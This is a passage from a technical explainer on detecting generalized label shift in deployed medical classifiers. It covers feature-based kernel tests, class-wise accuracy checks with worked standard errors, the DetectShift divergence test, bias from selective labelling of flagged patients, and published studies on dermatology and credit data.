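A single score may miss changes that affect other features. Roschewitz and colleagues use a test that works on whole feature vectors. They estimate the target's class proportions from the classifier's outputs, resample the source to match, and use a kernel distance to compare features from a frozen encoder. A difference that persists after resampling suggests that more than the class proportions has changed. It could also come from a bad estimate of the proportions, since the estimation relies on calibrated probabilities.

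Researchers used chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal images to test a procedure for identifying the type of shift. They created the shifts by resampling public data sets. With 1,000 test images, the procedure correctly identified 95% of the shifts in which only the class proportions had changed and 85% of those in which the images had changed too.

Tests on features were much more sensitive to changes in the images than tests on outputs. With 250 mammogram exams, the output-based test detected 25% of scanner changes, while tests on features from trained encoders detected at least 80%. Tests using encoders trained without labels were the most sensitive, and those using the classifier's own encoder often missed changes in the proportion of female patients.

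However, a more sensitive test of GLS is not always better, because GLS concerns the features that the deployed classifier uses. If a general encoder encodes the patients' sex and the classifier's features do not, the general encoder's features can fail the test even though the classifier's satisfy GLS. A rejection with another encoder is a reason to investigate, but checking whether the guarantee applies requires testing the classifier's own features.

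### Comparing each class with a few labels

Diagnoses for a random sample of target patients allow a direct comparison. A sample of 250 contains about 50 diseased and 200 healthy patients. Suppose that accuracy on healthy patients has fallen from 90% to 75%, as with scanners A and B. Even 50 healthy patients are enough to reveal this. If accuracy were still 90%, its standard error in a sample of 50 would be

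$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{50}} = 0.042,$$

so a fall of 0.15 is 3.5 standard errors. Uncertainty in the source accuracy, if measured on 500 healthy patients, lowers this only to 3.4. With all 200 healthy patients, the fall is about seven standard errors.

The test is weaker for diseased patients. With only 50 of them, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points, so the hospital would miss a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% more than half the time. It would need to sample about 1,000 patients at random to get 200 with the disease. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) similarly notes that when a test of covariate shift uses a small labelled target sample and a much larger source sample, the size of the target sample limits the test's power.

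The labels also provide a check on the estimated class weights. For both scanners, the weight equation implies a disease rate of 37%, while the labelled sample would show about 20%, with a standard error of 2.5 points. A gap this large is evidence against GLS, even without examining individual errors. Comparing rates would not reveal an exchange of equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients, because the rates would agree, but checking accuracy class by class would. In the earlier exchange, every flagged target patient is healthy, so ten confirmed diagnoses of flagged patients would be enough to reveal the problem.

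Overall error is a poor substitute for these comparisons. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) addresses how to detect when a model's average loss rises too far above its source level. This is a sensible way to monitor overall performance, but it can miss a drop in accuracy on one class. Suppose accuracy at the target rises to 95% for healthy patients and falls to 50% for diseased ones. The overall error is then 14%, slightly below the source's 15%, even though the classifier now misses half of the diseased patients.

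Equal accuracy in each class still does not establish GLS, because the features can change without changing the predictions. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, provide a test of the features themselves, called DetectShift. It relies on a decomposition of the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the target from the source:

$$D_{KL}(Z,Y) = D_{KL}(Y) + D_{KL}(Z\mid Y).$$

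The last term is the divergence within each class, averaged over the target's classes. It is zero exactly when GLS holds for every class in the target. For scanner A, the change in class proportions contributes 0.193 and the change within classes contributes 0.085. For scanner B, which passes the unlabelled test, the change within classes is larger, at 0.142.

To estimate these divergences, DetectShift trains a classifier on part of the data to distinguish the two domains, then applies it to the rest. It then shuffles the domain tags among patients with the same diagnosis and recomputes the statistic many times. Under GLS, patients with the same diagnosis have the same feature distribution in both domains, so the true tags should not give an unusually large value. Maia Polo and colleagues prove that this controls the false alarm rate for discrete labels even if the domain classifier is poor,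 although a poor classifier makes the test less likely to detect a real difference.

It is hard to train a domain classifier on long feature vectors with few labels. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest first training one on plentiful unlabelled data and using its output as a one-number summary of the features. Only the final comparison then needs diagnoses.

When the hospital also wants to compare patients of the same age, it has to condition on a continuous variable, so shuffling within exact groups no longer works. *Distance and Kernel-Based Measures for Global and Local Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Testing* (2022) found few methods for this more general problem. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) has since connected the problem to tests of conditional independence, which gives practitioners more tools.

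### When only some patients get a diagnosis

These calculations assume that the hospital chooses patients for labelling at random. In practice, as with the biopsies mentioned earlier, confirmed diagnoses come mainly from patients who already look ill, often because the classifier flagged them.

Suppose GLS holds, and the target hospital checks the diagnosis of every patient the classifier flags but only one in ten of the others. Among 1,000 patients, it labels all 80 healthy patients who were flagged but only 72 of the 720 who were not, so accuracy on healthy patients appears to be 47% instead of 90%. It also labels all 160 diseased patients who were flagged but only 4 of the 40 who were missed, so accuracy on diseased patients appears to be 98% instead of 80%. If the hospital checks only flagged patients, accuracy appears to be 0% on healthy patients and 100% on diseased patients, whatever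 the classifier's true accuracy.

Selection does no harm to class-by-class comparisons if, within each class, the chance of getting a label does not depend on the features:

$$P_T(Z\mid Y=y,\ \text{labelled}) = P_T(Z\mid Y=y).$$

The hospital could therefore label a larger share of its diseased patients than of its healthy ones, but it shouldn't label mainly severe cases, because severe disease usually looks different from mild disease on a scan.

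If the hospital knows each patient's chance of selection, it can correct the bias by weighting. Counting each of the 72 cleared patients ten times restores the figure of 90%, but the estimate for missed disease then depends on only four people. A less extreme selection, with 125 flagged and 125 unflagged patients labelled, yields about 90 diseased patients, compared with 50 in a random sample of 250. But the standard error of accuracy on diseased patients rises slightly, from 5.7 to 6.2 percentage points, because all the missed cases are among the unflagged. When referral depends on a doctor's unrecorded impression, the hospital doesn't know the selection chances and cannot make this correction, so a small random sample is more useful than a large collection of referred cases.

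### Published tests on learned features

Maia Polo and colleagues applied DetectShift to frozen features from two large pretrained networks, one for images and one for text. They changed only the class proportions, so GLS held by construction, and the test correctly found no change within classes. They also studied real credit records from Brazil between August 2019 and May 2020, using five raw financial variables rather than learned features. In those records, the distribution within classes changed more and more over time.

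The closest medical example is the retrospective study *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022). They trained a network to recognise skin conditions in photographs from an American teledermatology service and tested it on 1,843 labelled cases from Colombia. The largest accuracy gap between age groups grew from about 1 to 13 percentage points.

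To find out why, they summarised the images with a model trained on the source and weighted the cases to balance diagnosis, age and sex. The average summary still differed significantly between the two countries. One visible difference was the number of photographs per case, with a median of three in the source and five in Colombia among women over 65 with one common type of benign growth. The network averaged the features of all photographs in a case.

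This is good evidence that images with the same diagnosis differed, but it does not quite test GLS. Schrouff and colleagues held age and sex constant, while GLS compares everyone with the same diagnosis. The Colombian patients were older, so the features of a class could differ even if patients of the same age looked alike. The test also compares only averages and would miss a change in the spread of the features.

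More recent work sometimes assumes the invariance instead of testing it. In *Learning to Test*, Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2026) use a frozen encoder to test whether a power grid or other physical system has become less safe under new conditions. Their guarantee requires stable and unstable cases to each keep the same feature distribution under those conditions, which is GLS under another name. When they deliberately violated this requirement, the test still gave correct decisions as long as the violation was smaller than the system's safety margin.

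No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested the learned features of a deployed medical classifier class by class.
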